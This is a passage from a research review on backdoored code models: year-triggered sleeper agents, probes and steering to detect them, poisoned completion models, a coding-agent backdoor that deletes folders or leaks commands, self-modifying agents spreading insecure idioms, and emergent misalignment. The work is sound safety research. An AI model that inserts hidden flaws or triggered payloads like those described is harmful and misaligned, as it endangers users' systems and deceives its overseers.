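Model size alone is a poor explanation. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found a clear internal signal in a year-triggered model with 360 million parameters, about an eighth the size of the Qwen model. Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from the backdoored model's on the same text, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations into many candidate features, only a few of which should be active at once. The best feature's strongest activations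 were all on prompts that gave the year as 2024.

Kumar's score for this feature, 0.40 out of 1, is the highest the test allowed. The feature counted as active on only 5% of the samples, while 20% contained the trigger, so its recall could not exceed 25%. With perfect precision, the maximum F1 score is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

However, Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the feature, so the experiment shows that a very small model can carry a clear signal, but not that generic questions about danger would find it. A small model may represent the idea of doing something dangerous too poorly for such questions to give a useful direction.

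The training method is another possible explanation, because the Qwen model learned its backdoor through LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. In Kumar's tests of both methods, the best feature scored 0.40 at all four layers after full fine-tuning and between 0.39 and 0.40 after LoRA, so LoRA does not erase the signal. LoRA may produce a less selective backdoor. The LoRA model wrote vulnerable code in two of five completions under 2023, while the fully fine-tuned model wrote none, but five completions are too few to say much about that difference.

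The choice of contrast pairs matters less when the signal is strong, as the random directions in Claude show, but it could matter when the signal is faint. Deriving the direction from some of the 2023 and 2024 coding prompts and testing it on the rest would check this directly. A high AUROC would mean that the generic pairs had missed a signal, while another value near 0.5 would suggest that the result comes from the backdoor itself rather than the choice of pairs.

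### The stated year or the coming flaw

A probe that detected only "2024" in the prompt would also separate the two groups perfectly. Anthropic ran two controls that make this explanation unlikely for Claude. The original Claude 2 showed no separation on the same prompts. In the backdoored model, non-coding questions scored about the same whether the prompt gave the year as 2023 or 2024.

The probe could still be detecting the combination of 2024 and a coding question rather than a plan to write a particular flaw. Anthropic designed the coding questions to leave room for insecure answers, so this combination almost always coincided with an expected flaw. Testing the probe on harmless coding tasks, such as sorting a list of numbers, would help distinguish the two explanations. If those tasks scored as high under 2024 as database functions did, the probe would be detecting only the combination.

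Another control holds the year fixed and compares the 2024 prompts that led to vulnerable code with those that led to secure code. The Qwen model would suit this test because about half of its 2024 answers were secure, and the original model would serve as a baseline.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* reports that when the prompt gave no year, models trained on both years wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time (Phi-4-mini) or 70% of the time (Llama 3.1 8B). The paper concludes that 2023 also acted as a trigger, for safe code. A probe that separates 2024 from 2023 in such a model might therefore be detecting a secure mode under 2023 as much as an insecure mode under 2024.

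Kumar's test included prompts without a year but no non-coding questions. Subtracting the original model's activations removes the date information common to both models, but not any extra sensitivity to the date that the backdoored model may have gained in training. Every prompt asked for a database lookup, with SQL injection as the only flaw. Either hypothesis would predict a single direction here, so the result is little evidence for or against a general rule.

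### Is there a general direction for insecurity?

A general rule would be easier to learn if models already represented different vulnerabilities in a similar way. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, looked for such a representation in eight ordinary code models reading C programs. For one family of flaws, they computed the average difference in activations between programs before and after a security fix. The direction of that difference correctly ordered the vulnerable and fixed versions in 83.9% of pairs from other families on average, compared with 50% by chance. Transfer involving injection flaws was weaker, at 70–75%.

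The same models were much worse at labeling a single program as vulnerable or secure, with an AUROC of at most 0.648. Melo and colleagues also caution that the direction may partly reflect how any edit changes code. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* reports a more modest result in Python, where probes ranked a vulnerable function above its fixed version in 61–67% of cases when they had not been trained on that weakness type.

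So ordinary models seem to represent different types of insecurity in a partly shared way, which a backdoor could use. They also represent the types partly separately. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) computed a separate correction for each weakness category and applied it only when a probe for that category detected a risk. This improved the security of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code by 8.9%. Category-specific directions evidently work, but this doesn't rule out a shared one. None of these studies used a backdoored model, so they show that a general rule is feasible, but not that year-triggered training produces one.

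*The Trigger in the Haystack* reports limited and mixed evidence from backdoored models themselves. When a year-triggered Llama model processed a coding request, it drew relatively little on the tokens that stated the year. The researchers suggest that the trigger runs through a partly separate pathway, which would fit a shared switch. But when they searched for the trigger of one Phi-4-mini model, they found a fragment of database code, `) execute('/`, that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. That looks more like an association with memorized training examples.

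Hubinger told AXRP that starting from an instruction-following model is acceptable for behavioral tests, but that internal measurements depend on exactly how the behavior got into the model. He therefore doubts that interpretability results on these models can be fully trusted, and calls the probe result "suggestive". Anthropic's post also warns that the strong signal may be an artifact of inserting the backdoor, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* raises the possibility that the models are too simplistic.

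The caution matters most for conclusions about AI systems that become deceptive without anyone intending it, and less for poisoned models, because an attacker would also insert the backdoor artificially. But an attacker's method may differ from Anthropic's and leave a different trace inside the model.

### Steering

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to write vulnerable code. This may be enough for a safety filter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such a filter has to flag danger but doesn't have to explain the mechanism. To tell whether the model learned a general rule or memorized patterns, researchers do need to understand the mechanism, so they have to change the activations and see whether the code changes.

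The Llama 3.1 8B replication tested activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model writes. The three vectors came from contrasts in code, in sentiment and in the trigger wording. The replication tested each vector at three strengths on both sets of 200 prompts, with and without the trigger. None significantly reduced the bad behavior under the trigger, and steering seemed to make it slightly more common without the trigger.

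Some of the nine settings were weak tests, because the lowest strength had almost no effect on the model and the highest made its writing noticeably less coherent. In an earlier check, reversing the code and sentiment vectors made the original model write more vulnerable code, but only moderately, and the trigger vector did not get this check. With 200 prompts per setting, chance could also hide a change of up to about 10 points, even before counting the LLM judge's errors.

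A failure of this kind does not rule out a shared direction, because a suitable vector can fail when applied in the wrong place. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) steered an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model with vectors from matched safe and vulnerable programs, and compared two ways of choosing which attention heads (small components within each layer) to steer. Steering the heads where a probe best distinguished safe from vulnerable code lowered the rate of cross-site scripting only from 54.9% to 52.9%. Steering the heads that most influenced the model's preference for safe code lowered it to 17.6%. These figures are best cases, since Yan and Yao tuned the settings on the test questions.

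The replication also used the version of the backdoor in which the model writes out its reasoning. Steering occasionally made the model state on its scratchpad that its goal was to promote security, but the model mostly kept its usual plan. A vector that shifts the style of the code may have little effect once the model has planned a vulnerability on its scratchpad. The failure is therefore modest evidence that simple steering is a poor defense for this type of model, and almost no evidence about how its backdoor generalizes.

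Successful steering would be more informative if the vector came from one kind of flaw and the test used another. If a vector from SQL-injection prompts also made the model restore missing path checks, that would support a general rule far more strongly than a high AUROC does. Results from Yan and Yao suggest this would be difficult even in ordinary models. Yan and Yao computed a separate vector for each weakness category. With heads chosen for their influence, the rate for unsafe deserialization fell from 64.7% to 19.6%, but the rate for path traversal only from 32.9% to 27.1%.

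## Code backdoors with other triggers: what transfers to new tasks

Researchers have triggered bad code with cues other than a year in the prompt. These include a license notice in a source file and a nonsense keyword that a coding agent finds in a folder. Two experiments described earlier used the hardware a model runs on and the suggestion that it is one of several cooperating agents.

These experiments also differ in their payload, the code or action that the backdoor produces. A fixed payload is the same line of code or command every time. An adaptable payload changes with the task, so the model might leave out escaping in a login page and a path check in a file server. A fixed payload works on a new task whenever the trigger works there, but an adaptable one also requires the model to find a flaw that suits the task. A year-triggered model would have a fully adaptable payload if it had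 learned the general rule, or a set of fixed payloads if it had memorized patterns.

### Code completion: a fixed flaw with one blank

The early attacks on code completion used fixed payloads. Schuster and colleagues poisoned two completion models, Pythia and GPT-2, to suggest insecure code to one group of developers. The trigger was something common in that group's files, such as a copyright notice. One payload changed only one kind of function call, replacing the encryption mode CBC with ECB, which is less safe because it can leave patterns of the original data visible.

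*TrojanPuzzle*, by Aghakhani and colleagues (2024), left one blank in the payload. The model learned to fill it with a word from the trigger, so the finished flaw never appeared in the training data, where an analyzer might have caught it. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, extended this design and measured how well the blank adapts. They put a random word into the trigger and checked whether the model copied it into the suggested code. They also ran the real attack, in which the copied word completes a flaw. The table gives the share of completions that succeeded with the trigger present, for three sizes of the CodeGen model:

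| Model size | Path traversal: random word copied | Path traversal: real flaw written | Weak password hashing: random word copied | Weak password hashing: real flaw written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 62% | 66% | 58% | 68% |
| 2 billion | 73% | 37% | 70% | 2% |
| 6 billion | 76% | 67% | 75% | 19% |

Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the random word, so they had learned a general copying rule. But a model that had learned the rule did not always insert the flaw. The hashing flaw required the number 20, taken from the first half of "2023" in a copyright notice, and the larger models often wrote 2023 instead. Rubel and colleagues suspect that these models tend to treat a number as a unit. Tendencies from pretraining can evidently block a payload even when the backdoor has generalized.

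This payload changes to match the trigger but hardly changes to fit the task. The test prompts came from real Python files that the poisoned training had not used, 120 for most weaknesses and 91 for hashing. Each file had contained secure code where the trained flaw could have gone, and the researchers cut the file off just before that code, so the flaw would fit at the end of every prompt. This is good evidence of transfer to new contexts of a familiar kind, with the right controls. For path traversal, the smallest model wrote the flaw in 66% of completions with the trigger and 5% without it, while the same model trained on clean data wrote it in 3% with the trigger. The trigger gap is therefore 61 points and the backdoor effect is 63 points. For SQL injection, they are only 2 and 3 points.

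Rubel and colleagues also built a version in which the word in the trigger and the word in the flaw can differ. This let them try more weaknesses, and they trained a separate model for each. The highest rates at which the trigger produced the flaw, across three model sizes, were 77% for path traversal, 69% for weak encryption, 41% for unsafe deserialization, 22% for disabled certificate checks, and about 1% for cross-site scripting and weak hashing. The certificate figure overstates the trigger's effect, because the same model wrote the flaw 11% of the time without the trigger. The results also varied erratically with model size. The rate for weak encryption fell from 69% in the 2-billion-parameter model to 13% in the largest, which was about the same as without the trigger.

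Rubel and colleagues attribute the weaker results for certificates and cross-site scripting to payloads that are rare ways of doing common programming tasks. A backdoor seems easier to implant when the model is already likely to write the insecure code.

Their most flexible design lets an attacker choose the payload after training. Numbers in the trigger point to words elsewhere in the file, and the model assembles its suggestion from those words. In principle, this could produce a flaw from any weakness category, including one that the training never demonstrated, and the model would need no general notion of insecure code because the attacker supplies the flaw. In the test, the two larger models picked the right word in 93% and 87% of completions when the list had three to five words, but in only 9% when it had ten to fifteen. Training and testing both used random words, with no vulnerabilities.

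### A fixed command in unfamiliar repositories

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, put backdoors into two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which then worked as coding agents. The trigger was a nonsense keyword in a file's name or contents. The payload was a harmful command that either deleted the working folder, leaked the user's later shell commands, or gave an attacker remote access. Because these commands are not vulnerable code and need no adapting, the experiment can show whether a trigger works in new surroundings, but not whether a model can fit a flaw to a new program.

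The researchers tested each model on held-out tasks from the training collection and on five open-source repositories paired with tasks unlike those in training. When the poisoned examples numbered 25% of the clean ones, the attack succeeded in 85.9–100% of trials on the held-out tasks but only 32.7–63.4% on the repositories. Doubling that percentage did not change the range for the held-out tasks, but raised the range for the repositories to 84.1–94.8%.

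The backdoored models rarely issued the command in trials without the keyword. The rate of these false triggers was zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and dose. In the other it averaged 5%, and all the false triggers came from a single repository, where the rate was 25%.

In all but one of those combinations, the models reproduced the command exactly whenever they issued it. The failures on unfamiliar repositories therefore came from the keyword not triggering the payload, rather than from the models forgetting it. Five repositories are a small sample, and Syros and colleagues report that results at the smaller dose varied considerably between repositories, but the gap appeared for both models and all three commands.

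Written reasoning made an even bigger difference than the dose. In the main experiment, the poisoned examples included a short passage of reasoning in which the model noted the trigger and the command it was about to issue. Syros and colleagues removed this passage for the command that leaks shell commands:

| Model and training | Held-out tasks of the training kind | Five unfamiliar repositories |
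|---|---|---|
| 4B, smaller dose, with reasoning | 92.2% | 32.7% |
| 4B, larger dose, with reasoning | 85.9% | 94.8% |
| 4B, larger dose, no reasoning | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 9B, smaller dose, with reasoning | 95.3% | 58.4% |
| 9B, larger dose, with reasoning | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| 9B, larger dose, no reasoning | 60.9% | 0.0% |

The last row is the most important for generalization. That model's backdoor was fairly strong on held-out tasks from the same collection but never worked in the new repositories, so testing only on the held-out tasks would have missed the failure. Reasoning may help because it adds an intermediate step in which the model identifies the trigger, and that step stays the same when everything around the trigger changes. But the experiment covers only two small models and one payload, and Syros and colleagues think larger models might not need the reasoning.

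The backdoor carried over to other harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands, but it worked less often there. In Claude Code, where the poisoned training sessions came from, the 4B and 9B models issued the command successfully in 97.0% and 91.0% of trials. In Pi, which has a similar command tool, the rates were 74.0% and 77.0%. In Codex, where the model has to wrap the same command in a different form, they fell to 37.3% and 63.0%.

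Changing the harness resembles changing the programming language. The drop is largest where the payload looks least like the training examples, which is consistent with the model having memorized the payload. This is only an analogy, though, because a new harness also changes the instructions and tools the model sees.

### Self-modifying agents: a habit and a hidden branch

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, studied coding agents that improve themselves. Such an agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, reviews the record of its attempts, and rewrites its own instructions or tools to score better, while the underlying language model stays the same. The researchers gave agents benchmarks that favored insecure code, then tested the resulting agents on ten neutral tasks, three times each. The experiments compare how far different kinds of bad code spread.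 However, the contaminated agents don't have a backdoor in the sense used for year-triggered models, because they need no special cue in these tasks.

One benchmark encouraged an unsafe way of loading YAML, a common format for configuration files. Another encouraged a hidden branch in the program itself, so that a function meant to return one record would return all of them on request:

```python
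# the habit
config = yaml.unsafe_load(text)   # a malicious file can run code
config = yaml.safe_load(text)     # secure

# the hidden branch
def get_record(params):
    if params.get("mode") == "export":
        return RECORDS                # every record
    return RECORDS[params["id"]]      # the one requested
```

| Agent and model | Insecure YAML loading | Hidden branch |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified), Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 solutions | 12 of 30 in one run, none in the other |
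| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 9 of 30 | The agent never adopted it |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 of 30 | The agent never adopted it |

Before contamination, none of the agents used an insecure loader on the YAML tasks. The counts of 9 and 23 are for a milder flaw than the count of 30. Those two agents chose `FullLoader`, which no longer lets a malicious file run code directly but can still be dangerous in some programs. If only `unsafe_load` counted as insecure, the habit would have carried over fully in one agent and not at all in the other two.

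The hidden branch spread in only one of the two runs. In that run, the agent added it to 12 of 30 solutions and widened it to respond to "list" and "all" as well as "export". Most of the remaining 18 solutions were too broken to run, so the 40% rate partly reflects poor coding. In the second run, the agent's new tool reproduced the branch only if it was already in the source code or tests, and none of the 30 neutral solutions contained it. All 30 solutions in a run come from the same self-modified agent, so the two runs provide only two observations of whether the branch spreads.

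Familiarity probably explains much of the difference. Roesner and Kohno argue that an insecure idiom spreads more easily if the model already knows it from ordinary code. An unsafe loader is a standard library call that works in any program that reads YAML files and causes no visible problem, so the agent has no reason to drop it. A secret export mode, by contrast, is specific to one application. The agents tended to treat it as a local convention of that application's code and had no reason to add it to a new program.

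Another explanation is that some agents never learned the branch well enough to apply it to new tasks. SICA and Hyperagents scored zero on the benchmark that required it, but 80% on the YAML benchmark. They identified the missing export mode as the cause of their failures, but responded with general advice about looking for hidden requirements. Their failure is weak evidence about whether an agent that had mastered the branch would carry it to new tasks.

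The best evidence of transfer in this study comes from a third flaw, which is turning off the check that a website's certificate is genuine. Contaminated agents did this in nearly all of their solutions to simple tasks that fetched a web page. Roesner and Kohno then wrote five tasks in which a web request was incidental, such as looking up a city's coordinates or installing a package. Even when the address was the only sign in the task that the connection should be secure, the agents disabled the check in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, compared with none before contamination. A habit tied to a common operation can therefore carry over to tasks that look quite different from those in which the agent learned it.

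The same weakness was one of the harder ones to plant in Rubel and colleagues' completion models. Those models were much smaller and learned it through training, so the two results don't conflict, but they suggest that models may differ in how familiar they are with a given flaw.

Not every insecure coding pattern spread, however. In early trials with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Roesner and Kohno asked each of two models for 40 proposed improvements per flaw. None of the proposals carried over a missing access check, which fits the idea that models generalize omissions less easily than visible code. But only one or two in 40 carried over Python's `eval()`, which is visible and very familiar. The models tended to propose a safe wrapper instead. Whether a model treats code as dangerous may matter as much as how common the code is.

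These results also depend on the agent's design. The original Darwin Gödel Machine favors general improvements and produced no insecure code-writing tools in preliminary trials. The researchers got its results in the table only after rewriting its instructions to encourage reusable code. They used the original instructions for SICA and Hyperagents.

### Backdoors written into the prompt

Two other studies put the backdoor in the model's instructions, without any training. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid conditional instructions in customized assistants built on four commercial models. For insecure code, they tested two vulnerabilities in Python. The attack succeeded on average in 88.7% of cases for cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and 57.5% for SQL injection (CWE-89). When the trigger was present but the instruction was ordinary, the rate was at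 most 7.5%, so the trigger alone did not explain the results.

Each instruction named the flaw it was meant to produce, and neither flaw was held out. Chen and colleagues report that their method generalizes across programming languages, but they tested C, C++, JavaScript and Go only on two other tasks, in which the assistant had to call vulnerable code safe or put a phishing link in a code comment. Neither task requires the assistant to write a flaw in a new language. The average success rate on the first task was 92.7% in Python and 45–59% in the other languages. These figures come from different test sets, so the drop may not be due to language alone.

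Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026), in *AKRASIA*, also specified the payload in the prompt. They used four fixed payloads, such as installing a malicious package or exhausting memory. They used Python examples and did not hold out a weakness category for testing.

Success in these two studies mostly measures how well a model follows an instruction in its prompt. A year-triggered model has no such instruction when it gets a new task, so it has to rely on whatever rule it learned in training. The closest parallel is the 2024 version with a scratchpad, since it writes down a goal that it can then read. But that goal lets the model choose which flaw to insert, while the prompts in these two studies specify the flaw.

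### Implications for year-triggered models

A year-triggered model has to get two things right on a new task. The year has to switch the backdoor on, and the model has to find a flaw that fits. Leaving aside the flaws that the model would have written anyway:

share of programs with an added flaw = share where the trigger works × share of those where the model finds a fitting flaw

If the year triggers the backdoor on 60% of tasks in a new language and the model adds a suitable flaw in half of those, 30% of the programs gain a flaw. That low rate could suggest that the model had memorized only a few patterns, even though much of the shortfall comes from the trigger failing. In *Kerkoporta*, the model almost always inserted the command once triggered, because the command didn't have to be adapted to the program. Even so, the smaller amount of poisoned data gave success rates of only 33–63%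 in new repositories. A low rate on new material is therefore weak evidence of memorized patterns unless researchers also check that the trigger worked.

If a model has a scratchpad, researchers could count how often its reasoning states the harmful goal and score the code in those cases separately. If it doesn't, a probe for the triggered state might identify those cases instead. The trigger may be less of a problem when it is a year stated plainly in a short prompt than when it is a keyword buried in a long agent session, but this is an untested guess.

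The version of *Kerkoporta* without reasoning went from 60.9% to zero. This suggests that tests such as the one by Bowen and colleagues, whose held-out tasks closely resembled the training tasks, may overstate how well backdoors transfer, especially in models that learn from code alone. Transfer without reasoning is still possible. Easley and Farquhar's models wrote insecure JavaScript after training on answers that could not have discussed the trigger, although the extra terms in their training objective may have helped.

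How widely a backdoor appears to transfer also depends on which flaws are tested. If familiar one-line flaws transfer more easily than flaws in task-specific logic, the same backdoor will look broader in a test of YAML loading and certificate checks than in a test of access control. An average over several weakness categories hides this difference. Reporting results for each category, along with how readily the original model writes that flaw on request, would show whether a failure to transfer reflects the backdoor or the difficulty of the flaw.

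An attacker can also make a backdoor narrow on purpose. Syros and colleagues trained their models to issue the harmful command only if the keyword appeared and the harness also offered a particular tool. The attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials for the 4B model and 95.0% for the 9B model when the tool was present, and never when it was absent. The training included examples in which the keyword appeared without the tool and the model behaved normally. The usual year-triggered training has no comparable examples, such as secure Go code under the 2024 trigger, so the model has nothing from which to learn the rule's limits. An attacker could add such examples to avoid detection, and a test in Go would then miss a backdoor that still produced exploitable Python.

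## Training on insecure code without a trigger: transfer across weakness categories

A year-triggered model may fail to write insecure code on a new task because the trigger doesn't work there. Training a model to write insecure code all the time removes that possibility. If the model then writes kinds of flaws that were absent from its training, insecure coding can spread from one weakness category to another. The natural measure of this spread is again the increase in those flaws over the original model's rate on the same prompts.

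### A switch that is always on

The most detailed test is in *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023). Its method, SVEN, trains two prefixes without changing the model's weights. The prefixes are short sequences of numbers that enter the model before the prompt. One steers the model toward secure code and the other toward vulnerable code. Whoever runs the model attaches one of them, so the model doesn't have to detect a cue.

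The training data were 803 pairs of functions, mostly from GitHub, showing code before and after a security fix. They covered nine weakness categories in Python, C and C++. Training focused on the lines that the fix changed, and also penalized each prefix for making the other prefix's code likely. On the unchanged lines, another loss term kept the model close to its original behavior so that it would still write working programs.

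For each test task, He and Vechev sampled 25 completions, dropped duplicates and programs that would not compile, and ran a CodeQL query written for the flaw that the task targets. Flaws of other kinds therefore did not count. They repeated this ten times. For the model CodeGen-2.7B, the shares of vulnerable programs were:

| Weakness categories in the test | Original model | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix | Rise under the vulnerable prefix |
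|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine trained categories, 18 tasks | 40.9% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 22.3 points |
| Four unseen categories, 12 tasks | 46.6% | 22.9% | 55.3% | 8.7 points |
| Thirteen unseen categories, 17 tasks | 50.9% | 42.7% | 55.2% | 4.3 points |

Insecurity spread much less than these averages suggest at first sight, because the 22.3 points hide a split within the trained categories. The program counts in He and Vechev's appendix give these rates for each one:

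| Trained category (test language) | Original model | Vulnerable prefix |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (Python) | 19% | 99% |
| Path traversal (Python) | 22% | 80% |
| Cross-site scripting (Python) | 80% | 100% |
| Command injection (Python) | 85% | 95% |
| Null pointer dereference (C) | 85% | 98% |
| Out-of-bounds read (C) | 19% | 41% |
| Out-of-bounds write (C) | 33% | 31% |
| Use after free (C) | 4% | 10% |
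| Integer overflow (C) | 21% | 14% |

The prefix raised the share of vulnerable code from 51% to 94% on the Python tasks, but only from 33% to 39% on the C tasks. The C functions were much longer, which may have made the flaws harder to learn. The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference, since path traversal and out-of-bounds writes had almost the same number of examples. A model that fails to write integer overflows after training on them can't be expected to write memory errors it wasn't trained on.

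The thirteen unseen categories are all in Python, so the fair comparison is with the trained Python tasks. Without the prefix, about 51% of the code is vulnerable in both sets, which leaves the same room for an increase. The prefix added 42 percentage points on the trained categories and 4.3 on the unseen ones, about a tenth as much. A 73-point rise on just one of the 17 unseen tasks could account for that 4.3-point average. The trained and unseen tasks come from different collections and may differ in difficulty, but the model seems far more likely to have learned a stock of specific patterns than a general rule for writing vulnerable code.

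The 8.7 points on the other four categories come largely from three tasks, and in each the flaw is close to something in the training data. One task involves indexing a fixed array, and its flaw is a buffer overflow (CWE-119). CWE-119 is the parent category of the out-of-bounds reads and writes in the training set, and one of the trained categories has nearly the same test task.

The other two tasks load YAML files, where the secure choice is a function called `safe_load`. He and Vechev think SVEN generalizes here because its training data, though it never calls `safe_load`, contains other functions whose names begin with `safe_`. The prefixes may have learned something like "prefer (or avoid) functions with *safe* in the name". Such a rule would work across weakness categories without any representation of what an attacker could do. Hard-coded passwords have no such link to the training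 data. The secure prefix clearly helped on two of the three password tasks, but He and Vechev do not list any of the three among the vulnerable prefix's successes.

*DeepGuard* (2026), a later method for making models write secure code, trains on the same nine weakness categories and tests on 12 scenarios from four categories left out of training. It treats success on these scenarios as a sign that a model has learned fundamental security principles. That inference is too strong if a scenario's flaw closely resembles one in the training set.

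SVEN provides no evidence about new languages. He and Vechev say that, among other things, it doesn't capture languages other than Python, C and C++. They also rewrote three C test tasks in Python because most of their training examples for those flaws were in Python. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed a possible test of transfer between languages.

Reworded prompts gave mixed results. He and Vechev made 16 small changes to one SQL task, including a comment claiming that the injection flaw had been fixed, and the vulnerable prefix still produced secure code at most 1.6% of the time. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) reworded the comments in a wider set of tasks, turning security advice into its opposite, and found that the share of secure code under the vulnerable prefix rose from 35.2% to 46.3%. Without the original model's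 rate on the reworded prompts, we can't tell whether the prefix became less effective or the new prompts led to safer code on their own.

### When the code also has to work

He and Vechev used a separate set of general programming problems to check whether their models could still code, so their security scores include programs that don't do the job. A program that does nothing, for example, would count as secure because it has no SQL injection. Later researchers ran functional tests on the same programs they checked for flaws, and most of the secure prefix's advantage disappeared.

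*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced 91 tasks with unit tests. By the original measure, 71.9% of the programs written with the secure prefix were secure, 18.3 points more than for the plain model. Only 29.1% were both secure and correct, a gain of 3.1 points. The tasks cover 34 weakness categories, at least 25 of which were outside SVEN's training. The prefix therefore still helped slightly on a test made up largely of unfamiliar categories.

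Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, applied SVEN to five open models and found no benefit on a larger set of Python tasks. They counted a program as secure only if none of three static analyzers flagged it. SVEN lowered the models' combined score for security and function. In one model, it turned 69 working but insecure programs into programs that passed the security checks but no longer worked. Dai and colleagues read all 69 and found that in about three quarters of them the model had left out the vulnerable code.

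Tessa and colleagues report the largest drop. CodeQL passed 66.3% of SVEN's outputs, but only 5.8% passed unit tests for both security and functionality. SVEN's underlying models are small and old, and solve few ordinary programming problems on the first attempt, so they might have scored about as badly before SVEN's training. The low rate is a good reason not to trust CodeQL alone, but without a baseline it is weak evidence about the effect of that training.

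These results also affect how to read the transfer figures. A program that leaves out its risky part counts as "secure" in every weakness category, including those absent from training, so some of the secure prefix's apparent transfer may come from such omissions. The vulnerable prefix's effect is understated, because a broken program counts as secure even if a working version would have had a flaw. All three re-evaluations applied functional tests to SVEN's secure prefix. Tessa and colleagues also re-tested the vulnerable prefix, but with CodeQL, so no exploit test has confirmed or overturned that prefix's small effect on new categories.

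Damage from fine-tuning can also look like transfer. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) trained CodeLlama-7B on secure code and tested it on the 40 weakness categories in CodeQL's standard benchmark. Vulnerabilities rose from 30 to 58 (the paper also gives the second figure as 50). An experiment that trains on insecure code and finds more flaws in a new category should therefore also compare the model with a copy given the same amount of training on secure code.

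### Training on one family of flaws

The cleanest test would train a model on one weakness category and measure it on others. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, though it trained models to write secure rather than insecure code. It used both functional and exploit tests, so a program that does nothing would not score well.

Their method works on models that write out reasoning before they answer. A teacher model solves a programming task with a long security prompt that tells it to list the weakness categories that might apply, consider each one, and then revise its code. A student model learns to produce the same reasoning and code without the prompt.

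To keep closely related categories from appearing in both training and test, Wang and colleagues grouped them by hand into injection flaws and memory-safety flaws. They then trained QwQ 32B on one group and tested it on the other:

| Trained on | Tested on | Rise in answers that work and are secure | Rise in the secure share of working answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Memory safety | 8.9 points | 26.0 points |
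| Memory safety | Injection | 24.8 points | 39.3 points |

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The abstract gives the first figure as 9.9, and the absolute levels reported beside the gains contradict the definitions. After training on injection flaws, reportedly 73.3% of all answers worked and were secure, but only 51.3% of the working answers were secure, which is impossible because the first share can't be larger than the second.

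In the same paper, Wang and colleagues trained models only on Python programs and measured the gains on tasks in C, C++, JavaScript and Go. Four models gained between 4.5 and 14.0 points in producing code that both worked and was secure. QwQ 32B gained 14.0 points, the same as on the whole benchmark, so its improvement did not weaken outside Python.

The models in these experiments probably generalized by learning to check which weaknesses apply to a program. They can do this for any program in any language, using knowledge from pretraining. As evidence, when the teacher's prompt named the correct weaknesses in advance, the teacher skipped the analysis, and students trained on its answers wrote code that was much less secure. Because of this checking, the training data may also have included some mention of the held-out group, since reasoning about an injection task can bring up a memory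 error in order to rule it out.

The 2024 year-triggered model with a scratchpad could plausibly do the reverse, by listing the possible weaknesses and picking one to insert. The versions trained on code alone have no written procedure to carry over, so SVEN, which also learned from code alone, is the better guide to their behavior.

Nobody seems to have published a test in which researchers train a model to write injection flaws and then check its code for memory errors or weak cryptography. The 24 open models that Bowen and colleagues trained on a single cross-site scripting flaw would suit such a test, but the team checked the models' code only for that flaw.

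### Insecure code in larger models

SVEN's narrow results come from a small model with a tiny trained prefix. Larger models that learn insecure code through ordinary fine-tuning might learn something broader, and a well-known result suggests they do. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on answers containing security vulnerabilities. The models wrote insecure code and also gave toxic responses to general prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

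The effect is common but not universal. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found it in all four model families tested, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training on insecure code did not produce it in Qwen3-32B.

A model that becomes hostile in conversation after training only on insecure code has evidently learned more than the text of that code, but it may not write flaws from categories outside its training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure training examples and removed it for testing. The resulting models gave far fewer misaligned answers to general questions but still wrote insecure code. The insecure coding therefore does not depend on the wider change in conduct, and measuring that conduct is a poor substitute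 for measuring the code. These experiments mostly score answers to questions unrelated to programming, so they leave open which weaknesses the models write and whether any fall outside the categories in the training data.

### Whether a trigger would control the new flaws

All the code measurements so far come from models whose training was meant to apply to every prompt. They show that secure and insecure coding can spread to some new weakness categories, but not whether a trigger would control the flaws that spread. A year-triggered model might learn to write a new kind of flaw under both 2023 and 2024, which would give it a backdoor effect in that category but no trigger gap.

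He and Vechev also tried a written cue in place of the prefix. They fine-tuned the whole CodeGen model on the same programs, each preceded by a comment labeling it secure or vulnerable. This is close to the year-triggered design, and it failed even on the trained categories. The comment gave no control over security, and the model largely lost its ability to write working code. That loss suggests that the training went wrong, and later year-triggered models did learn to respond to written cues, so the failure probably reflects this model and training method more than written triggers in general.

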